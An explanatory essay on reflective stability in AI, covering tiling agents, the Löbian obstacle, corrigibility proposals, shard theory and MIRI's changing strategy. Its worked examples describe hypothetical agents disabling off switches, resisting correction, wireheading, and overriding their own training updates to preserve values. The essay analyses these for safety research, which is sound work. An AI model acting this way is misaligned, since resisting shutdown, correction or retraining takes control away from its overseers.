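# Does reflective stability matter for AI built by machine learning?

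## What is reflective stability, and what did the early models of it assume?

A goal or a way of reasoning is reflectively stable if an agent that has it would keep it, given the chance to change it. The idea comes from theoretical AI research, much of it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. It grew out of a worry about machines that can alter themselves. Engineers might build a system with a trait they care about, such as a willingness to let people switch it off. Once the system can rewrite its own code or build a replacement, the trait will last only if the system chooses to preserve it.

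The theorists studied idealised agents with an explicit goal and full access to their own code. Today's AI systems are neural networks that get their behaviour from training. Researchers disagree about how much of the theory applies to them, and much of the dispute is about what the early models assumed. Shard theorists, who describe a network's values as a collection of learned influences, each active only in some situations, think the old models fit badly. MIRI itself changed course in the 2020s.

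### What can be stable

In *Reflective stability*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an agent stable in some regard if every successor it would agree to build thinks as it does in that regard. A successor is a later version of the agent or a new agent that it builds to act in its place. A satisficer, which is content with any plan whose expected score clears some threshold, would approve another satisficer as its successor. But it might also approve an expected-utility maximiser, which scores every outcome with one function and picks the action with the highest average score, because a maximiser would clear the threshold too. Satisficing can therefore survive self-modification but isn't guaranteed to, so it isn't stable. An agent that values only paperclips would build only agents that value only paperclips, so its goal is stable.

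The paperclip case concerns a goal, but a decision procedure can also be stable or unstable. Causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it causes, does badly in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a second, smaller prize alone. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites causal decision theory as a theory that fails to endorse itself, because an agent following it would sometimes do better to become a different kind of agent. A safety property such as accepting shutdown can also persist or disappear, whether or not the goal persists. Demski and colleagues warn that such a property will rarely persist in isolation. An argument that it will persist relies on other features of the agent's reasoning, which must persist too.

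The paperclip agent is as stable as any agent in this literature, so stability does not guarantee good values. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, generalizes this to agents with rival properties, each of which prefers to keep the property it has. We can therefore know that a system will end up stable without knowing which values it will have then, or at what point in its development it will become stable.

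### Why an agent would keep its goal

Suppose an agent that values only diamonds can rewrite itself to value staples instead. To use invented numbers, it expects to produce 100 diamonds if it keeps its goal and 5, made by accident, if it changes it. The rewritten agent might make a million staples and rate that future very highly, but the current agent makes the choice, and it gives staples no value. It therefore keeps its goal, because it expects to produce more diamonds that way.

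Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost all intelligent agents would protect their goals for this reason. The "almost" is needed because the same arithmetic would favour switching to staples if a collector credibly offered 200 diamonds for doing so.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They contend that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping the goal never involves neglecting the means to a goal the agent holds. This is a reason to doubt that rationality as such requires goal preservation. It is a weaker objection to the diamond example, because that agent chooses actions by their expected number of diamonds, and it must score the action of rewriting itself while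 it still counts diamonds.

### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

The diamond agent could quantify what its successor would do, but this is harder when the successor is smarter than its maker. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013). They called their agents "tiling" agents because each approves the construction of another agent very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

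The agent in the model takes an action only once it has proved, in a formal system of axioms and rules called T, that the action serves its goal. Suppose it considers building a successor that works the same way. It cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations that nobody has foreseen and may find proofs that its maker could not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required the agent's trust to rest on the successor's general properties, without a forecast of what it will do. Demski and colleagues restate this requirement as the Vingean principle. The first agent knows that the successor will act only on what it proves in T. To conclude that the successor's actions will serve the first agent's goal, the first agent also needs the premise that whatever T proves is true. Since it acts only on proof, it must prove that premise in T.

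Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. According to the theorem, a consistent system rich enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. For example, if T cannot prove "this bridge will hold", it also cannot prove that a proof of that statement would be trustworthy. The agent needs T to prove that its proofs are trustworthy for every statement, but T would then also prove every statement, including false ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

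An agent can approve a successor whose proof system assumes less than its own. If T0 is a basic system, T1 is T0 plus the assumption that T0's proofs are sound, and each later system adds the same assumption about the one before it. An agent using T10 can vouch for a successor that uses T9, and that successor can vouch for one that uses T8. After ten generations the successor uses T0 and can't vouch for any further successor this way. In this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, every successor has a weaker proof system than its parent, which is the opposite of what self-improvement should produce.

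Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but said these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle, and they left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, described one kind of environment in which certain proof-based agents can tile. The obstacle may not matter much outside logic. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and an agent that accepts being 99 per cent sure of its successor does not need the proof that the theorem rules out.

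Removing the obstacle does not by itself show that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketch what they believe are the first tiling theorems for updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, but no part of it is really trusting a later part. In the more realistic version, the agent chooses each action separately, and the proof works only by assuming that it never falls into coordination traps with its other selves. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with a weaker one.

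### When the option to self-modify does no harm

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked what a perfectly rational agent would do if it could rewrite itself at will. At every time step in their model, the agent picks an action and also picks either the policy (the rule for acting) or the utility function (the rule for scoring) that it will have at the next step. Each step is scored from 0 to 1, and later steps count for less.

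Their main theorem covers an agent that predicts its modified self will be the one acting in future, and that judges that future by its present utility function. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by the original function. It may still change itself in ways that don't lower its utility by that function, such as speeding up its code.

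The protection fails if either condition is missing. Everitt and colleagues call an agent "hedonistic" if it scores each future step with whatever utility function it will hold by then. Its best move is to install a function that gives every outcome the maximum score. They imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent types the command and no longer has a reason to play well. An agent that judges by its present function foresees that its future self would play worse, so it doesn't type the command. An "ignorant" agent also uses its present function, but it predicts the future as if it will always follow its present policy. Its forecasts don't account for the effects of modifying itself, so it is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.

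The result is narrow. Everitt and colleagues describe the good performance of their well-behaved agent as nearly tautological, since they define performance by the same function that the agent maximises. They also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do. An agent that keeps its goal fixed may still change in other ways. Trying out uncertain actions usually lowers the expected score, so the agent may remove its tendency to explore. If the designers intended its utility function to change as it learned more, it will prefer to become an agent that has stopped learning. If they gave it the wrong function, it will resist their attempts to correct it.

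### Corrigibility, the hard case

Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The goal-preservation argument implies that an agent has reason to resist both. Suppose the diamond agent has an off switch, again with invented numbers. It expects to make 100 diamonds if it keeps running and none if people shut it down, and it puts the chance of a shutdown at 30 per cent. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 70 diamonds on average. Disabling the switch takes effort that could have produced one diamond, which leaves 99. The agent therefore disables the switch, without needing any hostility to people.

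Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to write a utility function without this flaw. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Simply rewarding shutdown does not work, because the agent will try to stop people pressing the button if the reward is too small, and will try to get it pressed, possibly by doing something alarming, if the reward is too large.

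Armstrong's utility indifference was a more promising idea. If the button is pressed, the agent receives a bonus that raises its expected utility to exactly what it would have been had nobody pressed it. In the diamond example, both branches are now worth 100 and disabling the switch is still worth 99, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

Suppose this agent is writing control software for heavy machinery, and making the software obey the shutdown button would leave the agent with a hundredth of a diamond less. Both branches are worth 99.99 if the software obeys the button and 100 if it does not, because the bonus also makes up for whatever goes wrong when someone presses the button and the machines keep moving. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any value, however small, to pass its shutdown behaviour on to successors or to keep it when rewriting its own code. Its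 obedience is therefore not reflectively stable, even though it obeys the button today.

They found a second fault. The agent can gain by arranging its own shutdown to cancel bad news. Suppose its normal goal gives it 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the bonus rises to 10, and the agent values the arm at 10 as well.

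Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had solved the problem, and that a solution might require giving up utility maximisation. Work on it continues, and Nayebi (2026) still uses their conditions to define corrigibility. In models of this kind, an agent tends to preserve its goal, but it has an incentive to remove a disposition to accept correction if it can achieve that goal slightly better without it.

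### What the models take for granted

These models make similar assumptions about the agent, though not every model needs all of them. The agent has an explicit goal, usually a utility function that can score any possible future. It can read its own code, or at least reason accurately about what a changed version would do. It changes by deliberately rewriting itself, an action it chooses for its consequences. It also has enough computation to find the best policy across all futures or to search for proofs for as long as it likes. Everitt and colleagues defend the idealisation as a limit that increasingly intelligent systems may approach. They also deliberately overstate the agent's power to modify itself, reasoning that if an agent free to make any change refrains from harmful ones, the result should also cover agents with fewer options.

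A neural network has none of these features by design. It is a large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start at random values. A training program feeds in an example and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. The program then uses calculus to find the gradient, which shows for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. This procedure is called gradient descent. A language model first learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text, and later rounds of training make highly rated answers more likely. The loss is part of the training program, and no step of the procedure writes a goal into the network. Anything in the network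 that works like a goal is spread over weights that nobody wrote and that have no labels. An outside program applies the updates, and the network does not choose them. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar line for Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent learns from reward. The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, but they do not count this as self-modification because the agent follows one fixed learning rule throughout. A network's computation is also limited, since each pass through the formula performs a bounded amount of arithmetic. Training may still produce a system that pursues a goal, and engineers may give such a system the tools to retrain itself, but gradient descent guarantees neither.

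## Why do shard theorists say those models fit trained networks poorly?

In the early models, an agent decides for itself whether to change. A network in training can't make that choice unless it comes to understand the training process well enough to influence it. By then, training has already given it some values, which may conflict with one another. The goal-preservation argument might describe what the network does from that point on, but it assumes a single goal, which the network may not have.

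### A doubt from 2013

This doubt is older than shard theory. In October 2013 MIRI's staff discussed their strategy with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two Stanford researchers, Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. MIRI (2014) summarised the disagreements, including Steinhardt's view that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. According to MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky suggested that a paperclip maximiser could start as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into an agent with something like a utility function. Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed, but the conversation moved on before either gave a reason. Steinhardt later said that self-modification might be the wrong way to think about AI, then withdrew the word "wrong" and called self-modification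 one useful lens among others, and Yudkowsky did not disagree.

Yudkowsky also said that the Löbian obstacle might never arise in a real AI. MIRI valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, so at least one of the early models was never a forecast. Yudkowsky worried more about lasting damage from a bad rewrite. An AI will run into evidence against a false belief, but not against a goal that has changed by accident. He therefore wanted the core of self-modification to work without a new chance of error at each rewrite.

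### Agents that are slightly less than perfect

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) calculated how much small errors can grow. They used the model in which Everitt and colleagues had found self-modification harmless to a perfectly rational agent, but with a slightly imperfect agent that may choose a plan whose expected total score is up to ε below the best available. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. Since a step scores at most 1, the agent's expected total is at most 1/(1−γ).

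Suppose the agent adopts a policy that will start to perform badly at step t, losing an amount δ from then on. Seen from the first step, that loss is worth only γ^(t−1) × δ, and the agent can accept it as long as this is no more than ε. The loss it can accept is therefore as large as

δ = ε / γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1−γ). Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, which are invented values. At the start the agent gives up at most 0.01 out of a possible 10. After 22 steps the acceptable loss is about 0.1, after 44 steps it is about 1, and after 66 steps it has reached the full 10. Judged from the first step, the agent has kept to its original standard throughout. An equally imperfect agent that cannot rewrite itself does not deteriorate in this way.

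Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous in this model. If the agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, the loss has a fixed limit. That limit is 0.2 if the function is off by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is again 0.9. Tětek and colleagues prove similar limits for wrong beliefs and for discounting the future too steeply. Such an agent judges every rewrite by its nearly correct knowledge and never accepts one it thinks would make things worse.

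These are worst cases, and they assume that the agent can make any change to itself and that nobody can correct it. The deterioration matters only to people who care more about the later steps than the agent does, as its designers might if they added discounting just to make the computation manageable. Still, the result weakens the inference from ideal agents to real ones, because an agent that is very nearly rational may not be nearly stable. Like the older models, though, it assumes that the agent has an explicit utility function from the start, and shard theorists doubt that a trained network would have one.

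### Values as a collection of shards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in 2022, at first as an account of human values. When a reward arrives, learning strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Over time this produces many influences, each active only in certain situations, which the theory calls shards. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of wanting pretzels only when a bag of them is near. Shard theorists often write of shards "bidding" for plans or voting them down, meaning that a computation makes the agent more or less likely to choose a plan.

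Most of Turner's essay is a story about training an AI to make large numbers of diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are simpler. The only test is whether the AI ends up making diamonds, even if it kills everyone. Turner says that the details are invented and that advanced AI will probably be developed in a different way.

The engineers in the story start with a network that has learned about the world, including diamonds, from ordinary data and from imitating people. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects. Since the network already has a concept of a diamond, the easiest change is to connect that concept to moving closer. The tasks then get harder, from walking to playing chess and solving mazes, but each one still ends with a diamond, so the diamond shard grows more than any other. The engineers also offer choices, such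 as two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five, and reward the AI for taking the gamble. Other shards grow too, including one for seeking power, which helps with many tasks.

### How the diamond agent becomes stable

The agent keeps learning to predict what it will observe next. Its observations depend partly on its own actions, so it predicts better if it models its own shards. Someone unaware of their weakness for pretzels will wrongly predict that they will walk past the bag without eating any. Eventually the agent also models its own training, and can foresee roughly how an update will change what it values.

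Turner then applies the goal-preservation argument. If diamonds still dominate the agent's choices, it will want to keep valuing them, but it will have to protect its values from change. Further training may keep strengthening the power-seeking shard, new surroundings may activate different shards from the ones that governed the agent in training, and a sudden rewrite could leave a single shard in control. Turner imagines the agent installing tripwires that restore an earlier copy of the network if its values drift, limiting how strongly any one shard can act, and overriding some of the updates. The agent can read its own weights and test changes on a copy of itself, so its problem is easier than the one human engineers face.

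A commenter on the story doubts that understanding value drift is enough to prevent it. People sometimes open a web page while telling themselves that it will feed a habit they want to lose. If an AI can be like this too, it may go through a period when it would prefer to keep its values but can't reliably do so.

In the last stage, which Turner calls the values handshake, the shards bargain and settle on one shared policy. Suppose the agent has a shard for looking at diamonds, and it stops to look at some nearby and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more. It could have acquired the 100 first and looked at diamonds afterwards. A policy of acquiring first gives it more diamonds to own and as many to look at, so the agent rewrites itself to follow that policy. It removes other inconsistencies in the same way until it has, in Turner's words, "a reflectively stable, globally activated utility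 function".

Turner therefore expects reflective stability to develop. He agreed that a wide range of agents made of shards would eventually become something like expected-utility maximisers, but called this a fairly mild claim. On this view, the agent constructs its utility function late, as a way of getting more of what it already cares about. The older models assume a utility function from the start and describe what an ideal maximiser would do with it. Turner thinks it would be extremely hard to produce an agent that settles on maximising one simple quantity, such as diamonds, and that MIRI should not have chosen this as a problem to study.

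### Dogs and diamonds

Turner gives a smaller example of the handshake, an agent with one shard for dogs and another for diamonds. It daydreams about dogs when it should be working, which leaves it with less of both in the long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this muddled behaviour yields 2 dogs cared for and 2 diamonds. One coordinated policy would yield 9 dogs and 3 diamonds, and another would yield 3 dogs and 9 diamonds. Either policy is better for both shards, so both favour dropping the muddled behaviour, but the dog shard prefers the first policy and the diamond shard prefers the second.

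A utility function can rank the two options only once it has weights. If the agent counts each dog as 0.7 and each diamond as 0.3, then (9, 3) scores 7.2 and (3, 9) scores 4.8. Swapping the weights swaps the scores. Whichever weights the agent adopts, it will refuse to exchange them for the other set, because it would count the exchange as a loss of 2.4. Either set of weights is therefore reflectively stable. The pressure to become coherent is a reason to expect that the agent will end up stable, but we can't predict from it which values the agent will have.

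Turner's best guess is that each shard's influence on the final values is roughly proportional to its strength, provided that the agent endorses the shard on reflection. It might not endorse a dislike of spiders, for example. Turner has also argued that the shards would reject any utility function with foreseeably absurd results, such as a universe filled with objects that barely count as dogs or diamonds. The person who had asked about maximisers still worried that the shards might misjudge the function they were choosing, or choose one that suited the AI and not us. Another worry was that competition might force the AI to become more like a maximiser before it was ready.

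### Must values withstand unlimited optimisation?

An ideal maximiser searches every possible plan for the one with the highest score. If its scoring rule has a flaw anywhere, the search will find it, so the rule must be right even for bizarre plans nobody has thought of. Turner denies that a trained agent needs values this robust, because the diamond shard also influences which plans the agent considers. If the agent foresees that searching for ways to exploit errors in its own concept of a diamond won't produce diamonds, it has no reason to start. Turner compares such a search to looking for the plan that one's future self would rate highest as time spent with friends, which would probably lead to daydreaming alone.

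A commenter asked how this kind of search differs from thinking long and hard about what to do. If the agent considered every possible plan, the two would seem the same. Turner was confident that they differ, but had not yet found a general rule for which high-scoring plans an agent would decline to examine. The reply is therefore more convincing for an agent that considers a modest number of plans than for one that searches very widely, which is the kind the older theory was mostly about.

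The researcher John Wentworth raised the related problem that the people giving rewards will make some systematic mistakes, such as rewarding the AI for a convincing fake diamond. A shard for things that look like diamonds would earn reward whenever a shard for real diamonds did, and also for the fakes, so Wentworth expected it to dominate. Turner expected the agent to have both shards, and thought a few wrong rewards would do little harm among many right ones.

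Another commenter pointed out that the order of events could decide this. If the agent already wants to go on valuing diamonds when it discovers the pattern in the mistakes, it will avoid exploiting them, because the resulting rewards would change its values. If it discovers the pattern earlier, it will exploit the mistakes and be left with different values to protect. One commenter replied that the agent was more likely to discover the pattern first, since noticing a pattern is simpler than steering one's own training. Another replied that self-knowledge would come early, because predicting its own behaviour is useful to the agent from the start. Nobody had evidence to settle the question, but in both cases the agent protects the values it has when it becomes reflective, so which values it keeps depends partly on when it becomes stable.

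### What would survive reflection?

In an October 2022 response to the diamond story, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that an AI trained only to approach diamonds would never learn to think, and that tasks that did teach it to think would also give it goals related to understanding the world and using its memory well. Once it began to reflect, the outcome would depend heavily on how it resolved the conflicts among these goals. Soares gave an example from human values. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, someone might decide to care about victims they can't see, or decide that their horror at killing face to face was misplaced. People don't always side with the stronger feeling, either. Someone who loudly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only faint unease about it may still decide that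 the unease was right.

Turner answered that if a strong diamond shard is present when the handshake takes place, it will block any plan that yields no diamonds. In the dog-and-diamond example, this rules out a policy that yields (12, 0). It doesn't settle whether the result is (9, 3) or (3, 9), and it assumes that the diamond shard is still strong then. Turner accepted that Soares's worry was a real concern, and added that to last, a shard must be strong in some situations and also active in many, including when the agent reflects.

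Soares and Turner were partly discussing different problems. Soares noted that MIRI's original challenge was to build an AI that definitely optimises for one simple thing, as a way of learning how to direct a mind at a target. Turner wanted an AI that makes a great many diamonds, whatever else it does. His answer gives some reason to expect diamonds from an AI with a strong diamond shard, but it doesn't show how to keep a chosen set of values intact through reflection, which Soares saw as the purpose of the problem.

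A commenter on the exchange took a third position, that the final utility function would mostly express the one or few shards most closely tied to reflective thinking, such as a drive to do science or to gain power. It would not be a weighted mixture of all the shards, because the agent reflects with only some of them. The commenter compared the others to an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which few people regard as one of their deepest values and many plan around. Safety training might produce urges of this sort. If so, a shard's strength across ordinary tasks would be a poor guide to its influence on the final utility function.

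Another comment argued that reflection is a situation like any other, so engineers could prompt the AI to reflect during training and reward it for concluding that it wants diamonds. The result would then depend on how active the diamond shard is while the AI reflects, after its practice in mazes. This proposal makes part of the dispute testable, though the results would not prove anything about a far more capable system.

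### The missing middle

The AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that shard theory leaves out the step from shards to a rational agent. A commenter on the diamond story made a similar objection in more detail. The commenter argued that people had long assumed AI would begin as a bag of crude rules and end as a rational agent, without knowing what happened in between. On this view, shard theory leaves a similar gap, because it begins with rules such as "if a diamond is near, approach it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with each other, without explaining how the rules become such shards. Turner replied that the gap was somewhat smaller than that but still substantial, and admitted being confused about the ways in which shards resemble agents.

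This is a large concession, because the handshake depends on the missing step. A rule about approaching diamonds can't compare two policies and favour the better one. Some part of the network has to predict what each policy would lead to and connect that prediction to what the shard responds to. Without an account of how this develops, shard theory gives a reason to expect eventual stability but little help in predicting when it will come.

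Another commenter questioned an earlier part of Turner's story, in which later training builds on the first values to form. The commenter said this may hold less well for very large networks, because each update changes them only slightly. Training may also strengthen many competing shards at once, whereas in Turner's story the diamond shard crowds out its rivals. Turner replied that effective learning might well have the convenient properties the story needs, as it seems to in some people.

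In 2022 the evidence for shards in artificial networks was thin. Turner relied mainly on the example of humans, and found weak to moderate support in videos of trained agents pursuing goals their designers had not intended. Turner expected that interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, would show whether the picture is right. Researchers can look for a diamond concept and a diamond shard forming in systems far weaker than the one in the story. Turner thought they would probably need a better theory of how values form to predict which shards would survive reflection.

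## Did MIRI stop thinking that reflective stability matters?

MIRI spent years on the theory of how an agent could trust its own successors, and in 2024 it parted with the team working on it. MIRI said the reason was a lack of time and progress. It did not claim that the problem had gone away, though anyone who already doubts that the theory fits trained networks could take the decision as a concession.

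### What MIRI gave up, and when

MIRI recounted its history in its January 2024 *Mission and Strategy Update*. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust its successors, which includes the work on tiling agents. In 2017 it turned to a new programme, much of it unpublished, and called the year transitional because the new projects depended much more on hands-on programming. Soares later recalled being most excited about work that sought practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that would be transparent to an observer, unlike a trained network's weights.

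In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. People often misread the remark as a verdict on agent foundations. The same update named two pieces of foundational theory as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. MIRI listed reflection among the problems infra-Bayesianism might help with.

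MIRI moved away from agent foundations later and more gradually. In 2021 and 2022 it kept the team at the same size but did not try to expand it. In 2023 it put policy and communications first, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. They had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than expected.

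MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that Demski had been out of a job for over a month. The research continued without MIRI, and Demski and colleagues sketched tiling theorems in *Understanding Trust* the following year.

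In the June newsletter, MIRI still called the team's subject "one of the most crucial challenges humanity faces today". MIRI's Rob Bensinger thought it better that the work existed, but said in a discussion of the newsletter that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. By December 2024 MIRI had concluded that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". Soares and Yudkowsky went further. They think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. They still treat the problem as important, but judge it too hard for us.

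The decision had critics who shared MIRI's worries. One asked what a halt would achieve if nobody used the extra time to work on the problems that made it necessary. Another thought MIRI had read too much into slow progress, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same assumptions. This critic compared them to the physicists of the late 1800s, who searched for the ether for decades because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, and for whom progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped that idea.

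### The same story about a different technology

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier complained that AI had changed completely since 2008 but "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". The book argues that neural networks will end up with strange values that nobody chose, because engineers grow them rather than design them. Yet Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that engineers would design AI by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would shift suddenly as it improved itself into a superintelligence. If that is right, Collier wrote, it hardly matters how people built the weaker system that came before.

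Collier also thought the new technology might be good news, because networks learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, and because companies have made openly hostile chatbots rare. Collier added that the book barely defends the idea of a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff.

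A defender of the book replied that its argument has two layers, and that Collier had missed how the second changed the argument. The older layer is reflective stability: even if engineers give an AI the right goal, the goal must survive the AI's attempts to improve its own thinking. Agent foundations was meant to solve this by careful design. Deep learning adds the problem of getting the right goal into the system when nobody can write it there or read it off the weights. The stability problem remains, and it can arise without a takeoff in a system that learns to think better, as people routinely do. The defender said that the book makes this older argument mostly by analogy, and pointed readers to the book's online resources, which MIRI's staff assembled.

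To illustrate how the layers combine with invented numbers, suppose engineers who write a goal by hand get it right 80 per cent of the time, and a correct goal survives later revision half the time. The chance of ending with the right goal is then 40 per cent. If training instils the right goal only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 5 per cent. So the conclusion did become gloomier, but Collier is right that it points in the same direction as before. Collier's point about human writing is a reason to raise the 10 per cent. But even at 100 per cent, the overall chance would be 50 per cent, unless learning from people also teaches a system to revise its values in ways that people would accept. It might, since human writing includes a great deal of reflection on values, and the two-layer reply gives no reason to rule this out.

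Collier later agreed that the review had described the takeoff in too extreme terms, but still held that the book's scenario needs a sharp break between the first AI with general human-level ability and the systems before it. In the thread *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier added that gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety, but gives a strong reason to think we might be fine. This is a good argument about the chances of recovering from failure, because if systems improve slowly, people can study many that revise their thinking a little before they meet one that revises it a lot. The argument is less useful against the stability problem itself, because a system can also lose a goal slowly. And if values come under pressure only when a system can understand and influence its own training, the weaker systems may give little warning.

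### The argument from deep change

The two-layer reply assumes that learning to think better puts a system's values at risk. The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has argued for this assumption without using a utility function or proofs. Benson-Tilsen complains that the field took reflective stability to be about guarantees or ideal rationality and missed something simpler.

Benson-Tilsen argues that a highly capable mind has to gain new knowledge, and that on hard new problems this means changing how it thinks. Changes that deep put every part of the mind, including its concepts, constraints and basic design, under pressure from its own pursuit of its goals. A part lasts under that pressure only if something makes it last, and the same is true of the property that the machine doesn't kill everyone. The parts that last and help to set the mind's goals must therefore work in a way that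 keeps them in place, so the mind ends up with goals that it would keep. Benson-Tilsen allows for exceptions and "possible escape routes", but concludes that the failure of the older mathematics is no reason to move on, because "the basic problem is still there".

Einstein's case supports the claim that hard problems force a change in thinking. To get from the ether to relativity, physicists had to give up ideas about space and time that had shaped their earlier calculations. More careful calculation would not have been enough. But a lot of learning is shallower. A network's knowledge can grow while its learning rule stays fixed, and a network whose weights no longer change can still reach new conclusions by writing out its reasoning. The claim is more plausible for a system that keeps learning for a long time, or helps design its replacement, than for one that people train, freeze and later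 discard.

Deep change also doesn't have to affect everything. A physicist who gives up absolute time usually goes on loving the same people. Engineers can deny an AI access to its weights and to the program that trains it, but this doesn't stop it from changing its mind as it reasons. Over a long series of problems, a part that survives one revision may still get in the way later, but some parts will do so much more often than others. Corrigibility is probably among the parts most exposed to revision, while a harmless taste for short sentences might survive forever.

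That taste is also a counterexample to the claim that nothing lasts without a reason. The ideal agent that Everitt and colleagues described has no reason to make or resist a change that leaves its score the same. People can also preserve a property by retraining the system whenever the property weakens, for as long as they remain in control. A system can lose a property it has every reason to keep, as the slightly imperfect agents of Tětek and colleagues do.

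A safer claim is that unprotected properties tend to disappear at some rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each revision has a 1 per cent chance of removing a certain property. The chance that it survives n revisions is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about a half after 69 revisions and less than 1 per cent after 500. If the chance of removal is 0.01 per cent, the property still has a 95 per cent chance of surviving 500 revisions, and that chance falls to a half only after about 6,900. The property eventually disappears in both cases, but in the second, people may have replaced the system long before then. Benson-Tilsen's argument gives no figure for the rate, so we can't use it to predict when a system will become stable.

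A system might also never settle down. It could cycle, with each version preferring to become the next and the last preferring to become the first, or it could keep finding new considerations without end. But a system that reaches a state it would keep tends to stay there, while a system in any other state may leave. So if a system can reach such a state, we should expect to find it in one after enough revisions. This conclusion is substantial, and it applies to neural networks as much as to hand-written agents. But the paperclip agent is in such a state too, so we can't infer from this which values survive, which is what Soares and Turner were disputing.

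### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

One objection is that goals, at least, have no special tendency to last. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, since an agent that drops a goal no longer has it. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Those who expect any intelligent agent to protect its goals rely on means-rationality alone, because they want the prediction to hold whatever the goals are.

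In an online discussion of the paper, a critic adapted one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints on the first day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she stops. According to the paper, she was never irrational. The critic thinks she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it would not be.

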